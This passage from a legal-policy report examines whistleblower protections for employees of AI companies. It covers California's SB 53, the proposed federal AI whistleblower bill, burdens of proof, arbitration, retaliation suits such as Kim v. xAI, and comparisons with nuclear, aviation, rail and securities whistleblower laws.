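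Secrecy also harms the company. Researchers who don't know what their colleagues have tried will repeat their mistakes, and a safety team can't fix a model without seeing its test results. Rozenshtein himself doubted that AI companies could restrict information to small groups for long. California restricts non-compete agreements, so engineers move between the leading companies, and many of them know each other socially.

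If a company did restrict access to information, it might have reasons other than fear of whistleblowers. AI companies have to protect their model weights from foreign governments and competitors, which Bullock described as a hot topic in 2025. The law also requires some of this secrecy. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders as well as outsiders, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill. Some restrictions plainly improve safety. For example, an engineer who reports that dozens of contractors can copy the weights presumably wants the company to give fewer of them access.

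Blaming whistleblower laws for secrecy would require evidence that, after a law passed, companies restricted information they had no security reason to hide, such as discouraging safety test results. Neither Rozenshtein nor Bullock offered such evidence.

They had no evidence of loyalty screening either. An interviewer cannot easily identify a future whistleblower, but she can search a candidate's name for open letters, critical posts and past disputes. The law might therefore lead her to reject the people most likely to notice a danger, which would protect no one and leave the company with employees less inclined to report one.

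The nearest evidence concerns people who have already spoken out. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led its Ethical AI team, after she protested against a colleague's dismissal. The San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that she later said she had been terrified of never working in technology again. It also reports that the AI whistleblowers who testified to Congress or signed the "Right to Warn" letter have continued their careers. In Beri and Baker's cases from other fields, reporting harmed career prospects 43–57% of the time.

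These cases suggest that employers already avoid some known whistleblowers, even where protection is weak. They don't show that stronger laws would make the problem worse. The federal bill treats blacklisting as retaliation, which might help people like Mitchell, but a rejected applicant would struggle to prove why a company turned her down.

Officials might also become complacent. *Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing* presents a model in which an enforcement agency that expects tips investigates less when it receives none. Auditors then have less reason to work carefully, and under some conditions more whistleblowing leads to less detection. The risk seems small for AI in the United States now, because officials carry out few inspections to cut back. It would grow if governments set up a serious inspection regime.

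### What companies have told legislators

Bullock accepted that Rozenshtein's concerns were valid in theory, but thought they would matter only if companies were very worried about whistleblowing. Companies didn't seem very worried in June 2025, because they had expressed almost no opposition to the federal bill.

Rozenshtein answered that OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements showed that somebody in its legal department had thought about the problem. Bullock replied that technology companies write such agreements as broadly as possible because doing so has no downside for them, and that OpenAI dropped its clause almost as soon as it became public. He admitted that the company might have expected the clause to stay secret. OpenAI's quick reversal is weak evidence either way, because a company that feared whistleblowers would also have wanted to end the bad publicity.

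Bullock was right about the federal bill, but trade groups had already fought a similar one in Colorado. The Colorado General Assembly's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would have protected workers who reported certain risks to the developer, the attorney general or other authorities. TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, testified against it alongside the state's chamber of commerce and bankers' association, according to Law Week Colorado's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Protect Whistleblowers at Large Artificial Intelligence Companies*. An official from the governor's technology office said the bill would place "undue burdens and restrictions" on AI developers.

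Sealover, in *Artificial intelligence workers may get special protections in Colorado*, reported that opponents objected less to protecting whistleblowers than to particular provisions and to Colorado acting alone. One legislator asked whether the bill would undo the benefits of the state's new quantum computing hub, which supporters expected to create about 10,000 jobs, according to The Sum & Substance. That figure is a forecast for the hub, not an estimate of the bill's effect on jobs. The objection to Colorado acting alone is about companies moving to another state, so it supports a federal law more than it supports having no law. The House postponed its debate on the bill in May 2025, the last step recorded by Colorado Capitol Watch (2025).

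TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed California's SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. Their joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in September 2025, objected to a special whistleblower standard for one industry. They argued that existing law already covered AI and drew clear lines by protecting reports of illegal acts, whereas a "specific and substantial danger" was subjective in a field where researchers disagree about what is risky.

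The letter overstates existing protection. It says the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, but the Act covers fraud and breaches of securities rules. It also cites a California statute on unsafe working conditions, but that statute wouldn't help an employee whose company's model endangers the public.

The main concern in the passage on whistleblowers is uncertainty over which reports the law would protect, and the passage doesn't mention hiring, loyalty or internal secrecy. Fisher Phillips raised a similar concern about the federal bill in June 2025, warning employers about complaints over allegedly biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards or "other subjective concerns". The firm suggested that industry groups comment on the bill's scope, especially if it could cover every employer that uses AI.

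Some companies disagreed with their trade groups. Anthropic supported SB 53 and listed "clear whistleblower protections", including those for reports of danger, among the bill's requirements. By then the legislature had removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, which the committee's analysis lists among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The industry evidently cared about who had protection, and this weakens Bullock's argument, which relies on the industry's silence on the federal bill. Companies may have seen little need to fight the federal bill because it had not yet reached a committee vote.

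Rozenshtein also asked whether the industry's silence meant that the bill was too weak. Bullock conceded that it might be "to some extent, toothless", but suggested that companies might be silent because they have little to fear from whistleblowers if they don't plan to break the law or endanger the public. If so, the worst outcome would be a law that does very little.

A company with nothing to hide can still face mistaken reports, and claims from employees it dismissed for good reasons. A whistleblower law could therefore be both expensive and useless if many people filed weak claims and officials ignored the sound ones. Its cost would depend largely on how easily an employee can bring a claim and what each side has to prove.

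## Suing for retaliation: procedure, proof and the cases so far

A retaliation suit is about why a company dismissed someone, and the company has most of the evidence, including managers' messages, drafts of performance reviews and layoff lists. American whistleblower law addresses this mainly by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that her report played some part in her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

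### Going to court in California

An employee who loses her job over a report that section 1102.5 protects can sue in state court, as can a covered employee under SB 53's section 1107.1. She generally has three years to sue and doesn't have to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner first, though she may do that instead.

Most employees would add a common-law claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. California's version dates from *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), in which an oil company had fired a man who refused to help fix petrol prices. The employee must sue within two years and meet a harder test, showing that her report was a substantial reason for the dismissal. But a jury can add punitive damages if the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

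An employee who wins can recover lost pay and benefits and compensation for distress, and the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. Neither statute lets the company recover its own fees if she loses, so a lawyer can more easily afford to represent someone who has just lost her income.

The civil penalty is small. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it is capped at $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. The median Anthropic engineer earns about $10,000 a week. The institute expects private suits to deter companies more than the penalty does, which must be right.

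An early injunction could be worth much more to her. Under section 1107.1, as FindLaw reproduces it, a covered employee can ask for a temporary order as soon as she sues. The court must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the court told the company to take her back, her salary would continue and her shares would keep vesting during a case that might last years. The company could still dismiss her for an unrelated reason. Employees who sue under section 1102.5 can ask for similar orders, but nobody appears to have won one against an AI company.

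### Lawson and the burden of proof

Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets out the contributing-factor test for suits under section 1102.5, and section 1107.1 repeats it almost word for word. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence (highly probable) that it would have dismissed her for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had not reported anything.

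For years many courts instead used an older test from discrimination law. Under that test, the company only had to state a lawful reason for the dismissal, and the employee then had to prove that the reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court settled which test applies in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG in a chain of hardware stores. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours nobody had ordered, so that the store would have to sell it cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. He complained to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. A federal judge ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown that this reason was a pretext, but the California Supreme Court held that he didn't have to.

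The difference matters most when a company has two motives. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that an engineer's report contributed to her dismissal, and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for missing deadlines. Under the older test she would probably lose, because the missed deadlines were real. Under section 1102.6 she wins, because a 60% chance that she would have been dismissed anyway falls short of highly probable.

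Employers still win some of these cases without a trial. Proskauer's *California Federal Court Grants Employer Summary Judgment Despite Protected Whistleblowing* describes *Han v. Pfizer*, brought by a compliance analyst who had reported suspected illegal activity inside the company. He repeated his concerns when he challenged a notice that he was underperforming. Pfizer argued that his reports weren't protected because spotting such problems was his job. The judge rejected that argument, which helps safety testers, but ruled for Pfizer because of its evidence about his performance.

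Section 1102.5 expressly protects reports that are part of an employee's job. Section 1107.1 lacks that wording, so an AI company might argue, as Pfizer did, that such reports aren't protected. That argument should fail, because section 1107.1 covers only people whose job is to deal with these risks and would protect almost nobody if it excluded reports made as part of that job.

### Murray and retaliation without malice

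A manager can retaliate against a tester without feeling hostile towards her. He might like her, think she would be happier elsewhere, and want a team that argues less about launches. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered whether a lack of hostility is a defence under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the federal law that protects people who report securities fraud.

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and he had to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that people on the trading desk were pressing him to skew his research. Soon after, the supervisor recommended removing him, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012. The bank said it was cutting costs after large losses. A jury found for Murray, but a federal appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jurors that Murray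 had to prove retaliatory intent.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. An employee must prove that his report contributed to his dismissal, but not that the employer bore him ill will. As an example of an employer acting without ill will, the Court described one who thinks a whistleblower would be happier in a job without reporting duties. UBS had warned that innocent employers would be held liable without an intent requirement. The Court answered that an innocent employer can show it would have done the same thing without the report.

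Murray won in the Supreme Court, but in February 2025, thirteen years after his dismissal, the appeals court threw out the verdict a second time, by two votes to one, and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told the jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The majority thought this was too loose, because a report might tend to affect such decisions in general without having affected this one.

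### The route under the federal bill

Under the bill that Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate, an employee would first have to file a complaint with the Department of Labor. The procedure comes from a 2000 aviation safety law. Investigators decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe the complaint. If there is, they can order the company to take the employee back immediately, even if it objects. Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and then for a review within the department.

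If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the employee can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury, unless she caused the delay in bad faith. Many employees would probably have this option, because a contested case has to go through an investigation, a hearing and a review. An employee who wins is entitled to her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

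The bill has two drafting problems that could hurt employees, one of which involves deadlines. An employee has up to six years to sue, or three from when she learned the key facts. But she can go to court only after complaining to the department. The aviation law gives people 90 days to do that, and the bill doesn't set a different deadline. An employee who relied on the six-year limit and waited six months to complain would probably have lost her claim.

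The other problem is that the bill doesn't specify which burdens of proof apply in court. It applies the aviation law's burdens, which are the same contributing-factor test, to complaints before the department. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies them both there and in court, and Murray's victory depended on that. A judge would probably read the AI bill the same way, since the case in court continues the same claim. But a company could argue that Congress left the words out on purpose, and that the employee must prove the company would have kept her if she had not reported. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that applies the same burdens in court.

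| | California, sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Suit in state court | Complaint to the Department of Labor |
| Deadline for the first step | Generally three years | Probably 90 days |
| What the employee proves | The report contributed to the punishment | The same before the department; the bill doesn't specify for courts |
| What the employer proves | It is highly probable that it would have done the same anyway | The same before the department; the bill doesn't specify for courts |
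| Lost pay | Once | Twice, with interest |
| Old job back | The court may order it | The employee must get it |
| Arbitration clause in her contract | Usually binding | Not binding |

### Arbitration

Many employees give up the right to sue in court by signing an arbitration clause when they take the job. The clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator, usually with no jury, no public hearing and almost no chance of appeal. Federal law requires courts to enforce these clauses even where state law forbids them. California passed a law to stop employers from requiring them as a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court blocked it in 2023. An employee with a claim under SB 53's whistleblower rules may therefore have to bring it before an arbitrator instead of a judge.

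Congress has exempted some claims from forced arbitration, including Sarbanes-Oxley claims and, since 2022, cases involving sexual harassment. In November 2026 a federal appeals court applied the harassment exception to eight former employees of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, who claim it fired them for complaining about his sexually charged social media posts. They can stay in court without first showing that their harassment claims are adequate, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX's arbitration clauses* (Holland, 2026) reports that the judges split two to one. An engineer whose only complaint was about nerve agents could not use the harassment exception.

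Arbitration also keeps cases out of public view. OpenAI (2025) stated in a court filing that a former finance employee of xAI had left because he would not tolerate unlawful activity there, and that he had filed an arbitration demand describing it. This is an allegation by xAI's opponent in the lawsuit, and the public may never learn what the arbitrator decides. The handful of known suits against AI companies therefore can't show how many employees have brought claims.

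### What unvested shares are worth

Equity makes up much of an AI engineer's pay, and most grants vest over several years. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $2 million that vest evenly over four years, and the company dismisses her after 18 months. She keeps $750,000 and loses $1.25 million. For many engineers, losing the unvested shares would be worse than losing the salary.

The employee-side law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw writes in *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* that forfeited equity can form part of the damages. (The same page wrongly suggests that section 1102.5 protects reports of threats to public safety that break no law.) The amount is open to argument, because the company will point out that AI engineers change jobs often. If the jury thinks she would have stayed one more year, the lost shares are worth $500,000.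 She gets the full $1.25 million only if the jury thinks she would have stayed all 30 months.

The price is just as uncertain, because shares in a private company have no daily market price and their value may have tripled or collapsed by the time of the trial. Reinstatement avoids most of these arguments, since the shares go on vesting. But the engineer would again work under people she has accused of breaking the law, which may be why many whistleblowers would rather have the money.

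### A tester, a bad review and a reorganisation

Suppose a safety tester works for a large frontier developer in San Francisco and has two good annual reviews.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | She writes to her manager that a new model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, and that releasing it would breach the company's published safety framework |
| 16 March | The company releases the model |
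| 20 April | The manager rates her "below expectations", citing missed deadlines |
| 18 May | The manager puts her name on a list of jobs to cut |
| 8 June | The company reorganises the safety team and dismisses six of its forty members, including her |

She must first show that she made a protected report. She told someone with authority over her that the company was ignoring its framework, which would violate SB 53, and she needs only reasonable cause to believe this. The manager had already seen the test results, but that doesn't disqualify her report. In a 2023 case about a bartender's unpaid wages, the California Supreme Court held that telling an employer something it already knows can still count as a disclosure.

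Dismissal is clearly retaliation if the report contributed to it. A bad review alone is less clearly retaliation, because courts ask whether it materially affected the job. Here the review helped to end the job, so she can use it in her claim.

Then she has to connect the report with the dismissal. Her best evidence is that her ratings fell seven weeks after the report, and that the manager who received it also put her on the list. She would ask for his messages and for the names of colleagues who missed as many deadlines and kept their jobs. She doesn't have to prove that the reorganisation was a sham, since a company can have a real need to cut six jobs and still pick one of the six people because she complained.

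Section 98.6 of the Labor Code could also help her. It creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of protected conduct. The review came 49 days after her report, but the dismissal came 98 days after it, outside that period. If she also objected in writing when the company released the model on 16 March, the dismissal falls within 90 days of that second report. An employee who has already reported a danger should probably put later objections in writing too.

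The company then has to show that it would have dismissed her anyway. It will rely on the review, and much of the case will be about whether the review was independent of her report. If the manager marked her down because he was angry about the report, the company can't use his rating as a separate reason. The company has a much stronger case if a project tool recorded her missed deadlines in January and February, before she reported anything.

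The company should probably win if the finance department had decided in January to close her whole unit and everyone in it lost their job, even if her manager was delighted to see her go. If the manager instead chose six people to dismiss in May, with no written criteria, and kept two testers with worse records, the company would likely struggle to show it was highly probable that it would have dismissed her without the report.

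If the federal bill were law, she would probably have until 6 September to complain to the Department of Labor. If she filed on 1 September and the department had not issued a final decision by the end of February 2027, she could sue in federal court.

### Devin Kim against xAI and SpaceX

Devin Kim has brought the most important suit so far by an employee of a leading AI company. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) sets out his allegations, which no court has tested.

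Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and built the platform it used to collect training data. The company promoted him in December 2024, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. The complaint alleges that from then on he repeatedly warned that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 he moved full-time to the safety team. In August he sent the legal department a written report finding that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups, and Ba received a copy.

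Ba allegedly told colleagues that "AI safety is useless" and that AI would kill everyone anyway. On Friday 12 September, Kim briefed Elon Musk on the project. The following Monday, days before Kim was to present his work to the company's leaders, Ba told Kim the project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim called Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, into the meeting by phone, and Hendrycks objected. According to the complaint, Hendrycks told Kim that night that Ba had kept changing his reason for the dismissal.

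Kim brings five claims: retaliation under sections 1102.5 and 98.6, wrongful discharge, unfair competition, and breach of the duty of good faith that California law implies in every contract. He doesn't sue under section 1107.1, because SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect only in January 2026. A warning about biological weapons is now among the clearest examples of what that section protects, but Kim has to show instead that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI was breaking a law.

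This looks like the hardest part of his case. For the weapons warnings, the complaint cites part of a federal law against distributing bomb-making information. That part applies when the distributor knows the recipient intends to use the information for a violent crime, and xAI could say it didn't know its users' plans. For the discrimination report, the complaint cites a passage of California's Government Code stating that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the use of AI, which reads more like a statement of policy than a prohibition. The consumer protection claim seems stronger. If xAI told customers that Grok was safe and unbiased when its own staff had found otherwise, an engineer could reasonably think that was illegal. Kim doesn't have to be right about the law, as long as his view of it was reasonable.

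Kim also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid safety tests required by EU rules, until Musk intervened. This allegation may not help Kim much, because Section 1102.5 doesn't cover breaches of foreign law and he doesn't say in the complaint that he reported the alleged breach.

Kim has better evidence that his reports led to his dismissal, if he can prove what he alleges. Ba knew about the reports, the dismissal came on the next working day after the briefing with Musk, and the company had promoted Kim nine months earlier. The dismissal also came within 90 days of the August report, the period set by section 98.6. Shifting explanations are classic evidence of a hidden motive, but most of what the complaint says about them comes from Hendrycks. xAI's lawyers would surely point out to a jury that Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that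 Hendrycks co-founded.

Kim also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting. This claim is valuable because SpaceX was days away from a share offering when he sued. Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) said the offering was expected to raise about $75 billion. He bases the claim on the duty of good faith, which makes it difficult to win. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that this duty doesn't require a company to have good cause to dismiss an at-will employee. The court left more room for claims about pay already earned, but Kim had not yet earned his unvested shares. He may do better by claiming them as lost pay under the retaliation counts.

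The companies have said very little. They did not immediately respond to Reuters when Kim sued, Claims Journal reported. On 16 October 2026 Kim repeated his main allegations at a New York City Council hearing. Kang (2026) reported in *xAI Safety* that a senior manager at SpaceX, asked there about Kim's dismissal, said, "I do not know about that incident." The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she thought the manager was lying under oath, but a government relations manager might well not know why a subsidiary dismissed an engineer a year earlier. As of early December, neither a formal answer from the companies nor a ruling appears to have become public.

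### Figure AI, Google and Meta

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Newsio reports that he says he had warned them the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

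Gruendel's case resembles the tester's. Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* reports that a review on 29 July praised his "continued growth and impact", and that he says Figure cited a "change in business direction" when it dismissed him in September. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false. If he can prove that the company first cited a change in direction, poor performance will look like an afterthought, and the July review will make it harder to believe. Figure can point to a LinkedIn post of 30 June in which Gruendel praised its "safety-forward approach" and called its battery the safest on the market. Employees often praise their employers in public, so a jury might not give the post much weight. No ruling on whether Figure retaliated appears to be public.

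Satrajit Chatterjee's suit against Google is older and got past an early stage of the litigation. He was a senior engineering manager whose duties included evaluating a project that used AI to design computer chips. Bloomberg News' *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reports that Google fired him in March 2022, after he challenged a paper it had published promoting the technique. Google said it had dismissed him for cause.

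A disagreement about a scientific paper isn't a protected report, but Chatterjee's suit against Google survived because he claimed more than that. In a tentative ruling in July 2023, Judge Frederick Chung held that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in something illegal, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer's whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). At that stage a judge assumes the employee's facts are true, so the ruling did not decide whether Google retaliated. No later decision on that question appears to have been widely reported.

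The Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't protect every serious warning, as Attaullah Baig's suit against Meta shows. Baig worked on security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, and says Meta fired him soon after he told its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he had gone to the SEC. He filed a complaint under the act with the Department of Labor, then moved to federal court because more than 180 days had passed without a final decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*. A WhatsApp spokesperson said the department had dismissed his complaint. It could have done so without issuing a final decision, because an employee can object to a dismissal by the investigators and keep the case open.

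WhatsApp's spokesperson also disputed that Baig had been head of security, calling him a level 1 engineering manager with several directors above him. Baig's lawyer produced a press release and emails from Meta employees that used the title.

In March 2026 Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's claim without deciding why Meta had fired him. She found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported a breach of SEC rules or the elements of fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* describes his reports as concerning cybersecurity rather than internal accounting controls. The judge allowed him to file an amended complaint.

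An engineer who told the SEC that her company was guarding its model weights poorly could lose in the same way. She would have to explain how the weak security misled investors, though her real concern was that a foreign government might steal the model. The federal AI bill would protect reports of security vulnerabilities without requiring any link to investors.

### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

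Some of the most disputed dismissals have not led to any known lawsuit. For example, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026 and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies.

If she sued in California, she would first have to show that her objections to a product launch concerned a violation of law or fell under section 1107.1. Thinking the launch unwise would not be enough. The timing would help her show that the objections contributed to her dismissal. The outcome would then depend mainly on the discrimination complaint. OpenAI could meet even the clear-and-convincing standard if the colleague complained before the objections, the investigators knew nothing about them, and the company had dismissed other executives for similar conduct. It could not meet that standard if managers went looking for a complaint after she objected. A court could order OpenAI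 to hand over the file on the complaint, which is a good reason to let such cases go to court.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described more direct evidence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent board members a memo calling the company's security inadequate against foreign spies. OpenAI later fired him, in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said the company told him the memo was a large part of why it fired him instead of warning him. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal.

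If a manager said that, it would very likely satisfy the contributing-factor test, because it is an admission that the memo influenced the decision. It still wouldn't have been enough, because California law at the time protected him only if he had reasonable cause to think that the weak security broke a law, and no AI statute then required a company to guard its models.

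## How nuclear, transport and securities whistleblower laws compare

The rail whistleblower statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, protects employees who report "a hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith, whether or not the condition breaks a rule. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says he warned OpenAI's board about weak security, would have had a stronger claim if he had worked for a railroad. OSHA (the Occupational Safety and Health Administration), the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, investigates retaliation complaints under the rail law and more than 20 others.

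Grassley's AI bill borrows heavily from these laws. The phrase "any lawful act" appears in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the complaint procedure comes from the aviation law of 2000. Double back pay and the six-year limit on suing match the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. This mixture probably explains why the bill's deadlines could mislead employees. Under Dodd-Frank, an employee can go straight to federal court, so she has the full six years. The AI bill sets the same limit but uses the aviation procedure, which requires employees to file a complaint within 90 days.

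### Nuclear power: a regulator that can punish retaliation

Congress first protected nuclear workers from retaliation in 1978. The current law, as given in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, covers employees who tell their employer about an alleged breach of nuclear safety law, refuse to take part in one, testify about one, or help with official proceedings. In 1992 Congress extended the deadline for retaliation complaints from 30 days to 180 and made clear that the law covers internal reports, according to the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992).

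The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants. When an employee complains of retaliation, the Department of Labor must notify the NRC. The department then decides whether the company retaliated, while the NRC decides whether the plant is dangerous. The NRC may not delay addressing a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation case is pending. If the department finds no retaliation, the NRC may not treat that as evidence that the hazard doesn't exist. An employee who is right about a hazard can still lose a retaliation case for an unrelated reason, such as missing the filing deadline.

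Under its own rules, the NRC can also fine a company for retaliating, or suspend or revoke the company's licence. A plant can't operate without a licence, so losing it would cost the company far more than one engineer's back pay. American AI developers need no licence to train or release a model, and in California the civil penalty for retaliating against an AI employee is at most $10,000 per violation.

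### Aviation and rail: hazards, and the procedure that later laws copied

The aviation law, usually called AIR21, protects employees of airlines, aircraft manufacturers and their contractors. The text in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* protects reports they make to their employer or the federal government about breaches of aviation safety rules, but it doesn't mention hazards that break no rule. This matters less in aviation than it would in AI, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates design, maintenance and crews in such detail that a serious hazard usually breaks some rule.

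AIR21 gives the Department of Labor 60 days to investigate a complaint of retaliation. The department must send the FAA the allegations and a summary of the evidence, so the complaint also serves as a safety report. If the company disobeys a final order, the FAA can fine it.

Congress reused this procedure for securities and rail employees, but it now gives them 180 days to complain instead of 90 and lets them move to federal court if the department takes too long. AIR21 doesn't allow that move. Sarbanes-Oxley was the first law administered by the department to allow it, according to the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)*. The AI bill includes the right to go to court but not the longer deadline.

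Another flaw in the AI bill is that it doesn't specify the burdens of proof that apply in court. The rail law's clause on burdens refers only to cases that start with the department, but in *Araujo v. New Jersey Transit* (2013), a federal appeals court applied the same burdens to a rail employee who had moved his case to court. A judge would have good reason to read the AI bill the same way.

Two provisions of AIR21 deal with abuse. An employee loses protection if she deliberately causes a safety violation without instructions from her employer. And if a complaint is frivolous or in bad faith, the department can make her pay up to $1,000 of the company's legal fees. The second provision would probably apply under the AI bill, along with the rest of AIR21's procedure. The sum is too small to deter anyone on an AI engineer's salary, and it would cover no more than a few hours of a lawyer's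 time.

The rail law is the closest precedent for protecting reports of danger at AI companies. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and protection doesn't depend on how the company responded. It also protects employees who refuse to work in hazardous conditions, but only if a reasonable person would see an imminent danger of death or serious injury and there is no time to remove the danger another way. The law requires the Department of Homeland Security to acknowledge reports of rail security problems from people who give their names, and to "take appropriate steps". The AI bill contains nothing similar.

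Railroad hazards are usually easier to check than hazards in an AI model, though, because an inspector can look at a cracked rail. The trade groups that called California's danger standard subjective could fairly say that experts who agree about the danger of a cracked rail would disagree about the danger of a model.

### Securities: silencing contracts and rewards

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of publicly traded companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors who report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of SEC rules. According to OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, they can report to federal agencies, members of Congress, and supervisors or others in the company with authority to investigate. Whether the law covers an AI company's employees therefore depends largely on how the company raises money, not on how dangerous its models are.

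Dodd-Frank added a separate right to sue, with larger awards and a longer deadline, and it covers private companies too. But in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC from retaliation. Paul Somers had complained only to senior managers, so he had no claim under the law. An engineer who raises a problem internally first, as most companies ask, risks the same outcome.

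The SEC's Rule 21F-17, which OpenAI's anonymous whistleblowers invoked in 2024, applies earlier than any of these rights to sue, because the SEC can fine a company for a contract that discourages reports even if nobody has tried to make one. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 because it made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement threatening discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from reporting. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees give up whistleblower awards. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that stopped clients from approaching the SEC on their own initiative.

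These cases are the best model for handling exit agreements like OpenAI's. An employee who is afraid to speak is unlikely to test her contract in court, so it helps if an agency can challenge the contract for her. Congress would have to choose an agency to enforce an AI version of the rule.

Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC also pays a person who voluntarily provides original information 10–30% of the money it collects, if the information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records awards totaling more than $60 million to 48 people. In the previous year, 47 people received over $255 million, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. A few very large cases account for much of the difference between years. In 2024, for example, two people shared about $98 million.

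The SEC pays whistleblower awards from a fund financed by sanctions on people who broke securities law, so taxpayers don't pay for them. Taking part in the wrongdoing reduces an award but doesn't always rule it out. In 2025, the SEC reduced four awards for that reason and eight because the whistleblower had waited too long to report.

A reward that is a share of a penalty works badly when penalties are small. The penalty for each breach of SB 53 is at most $1 million, so a case about one breach would fall just short of the SEC's threshold. Without the threshold, the maximum penalty would bring a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. The top of that range is about six and a half months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Reporting a danger that breaks no law would earn nothing. Luskin observes that Congress typically offers rewards only after it has set standards for a whole industry, which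 it hasn't done for AI.

The main differences between the laws are as follows.

| Law | Protected reports | Recipients | Deadline and route | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Reorganization Act (nuclear) | Alleged breaches of nuclear safety law | Employer, or officials through proceedings | 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor; court after one year | Old job, back pay, compensation, legal costs |
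| AIR21 (aviation) | Alleged breaches of aviation safety rules | Employer or federal government | 90 days to complain; no move to a trial court | Old job, back pay, compensation, legal costs |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act | Breaches of rail safety law; hazardous conditions | Officials, Congress or supervisors for breaches; none specified for hazards | 180 days to complain; court after 210 days | The same, plus punitive damages up to $250,000 |
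| Sarbanes-Oxley | Certain frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | 180 days to complain; court after 180 days | Old job, back pay, compensation, legal costs |
| Dodd-Frank | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | Generally six years to sue in federal court | Old job, double back pay, legal costs; separate rewards |
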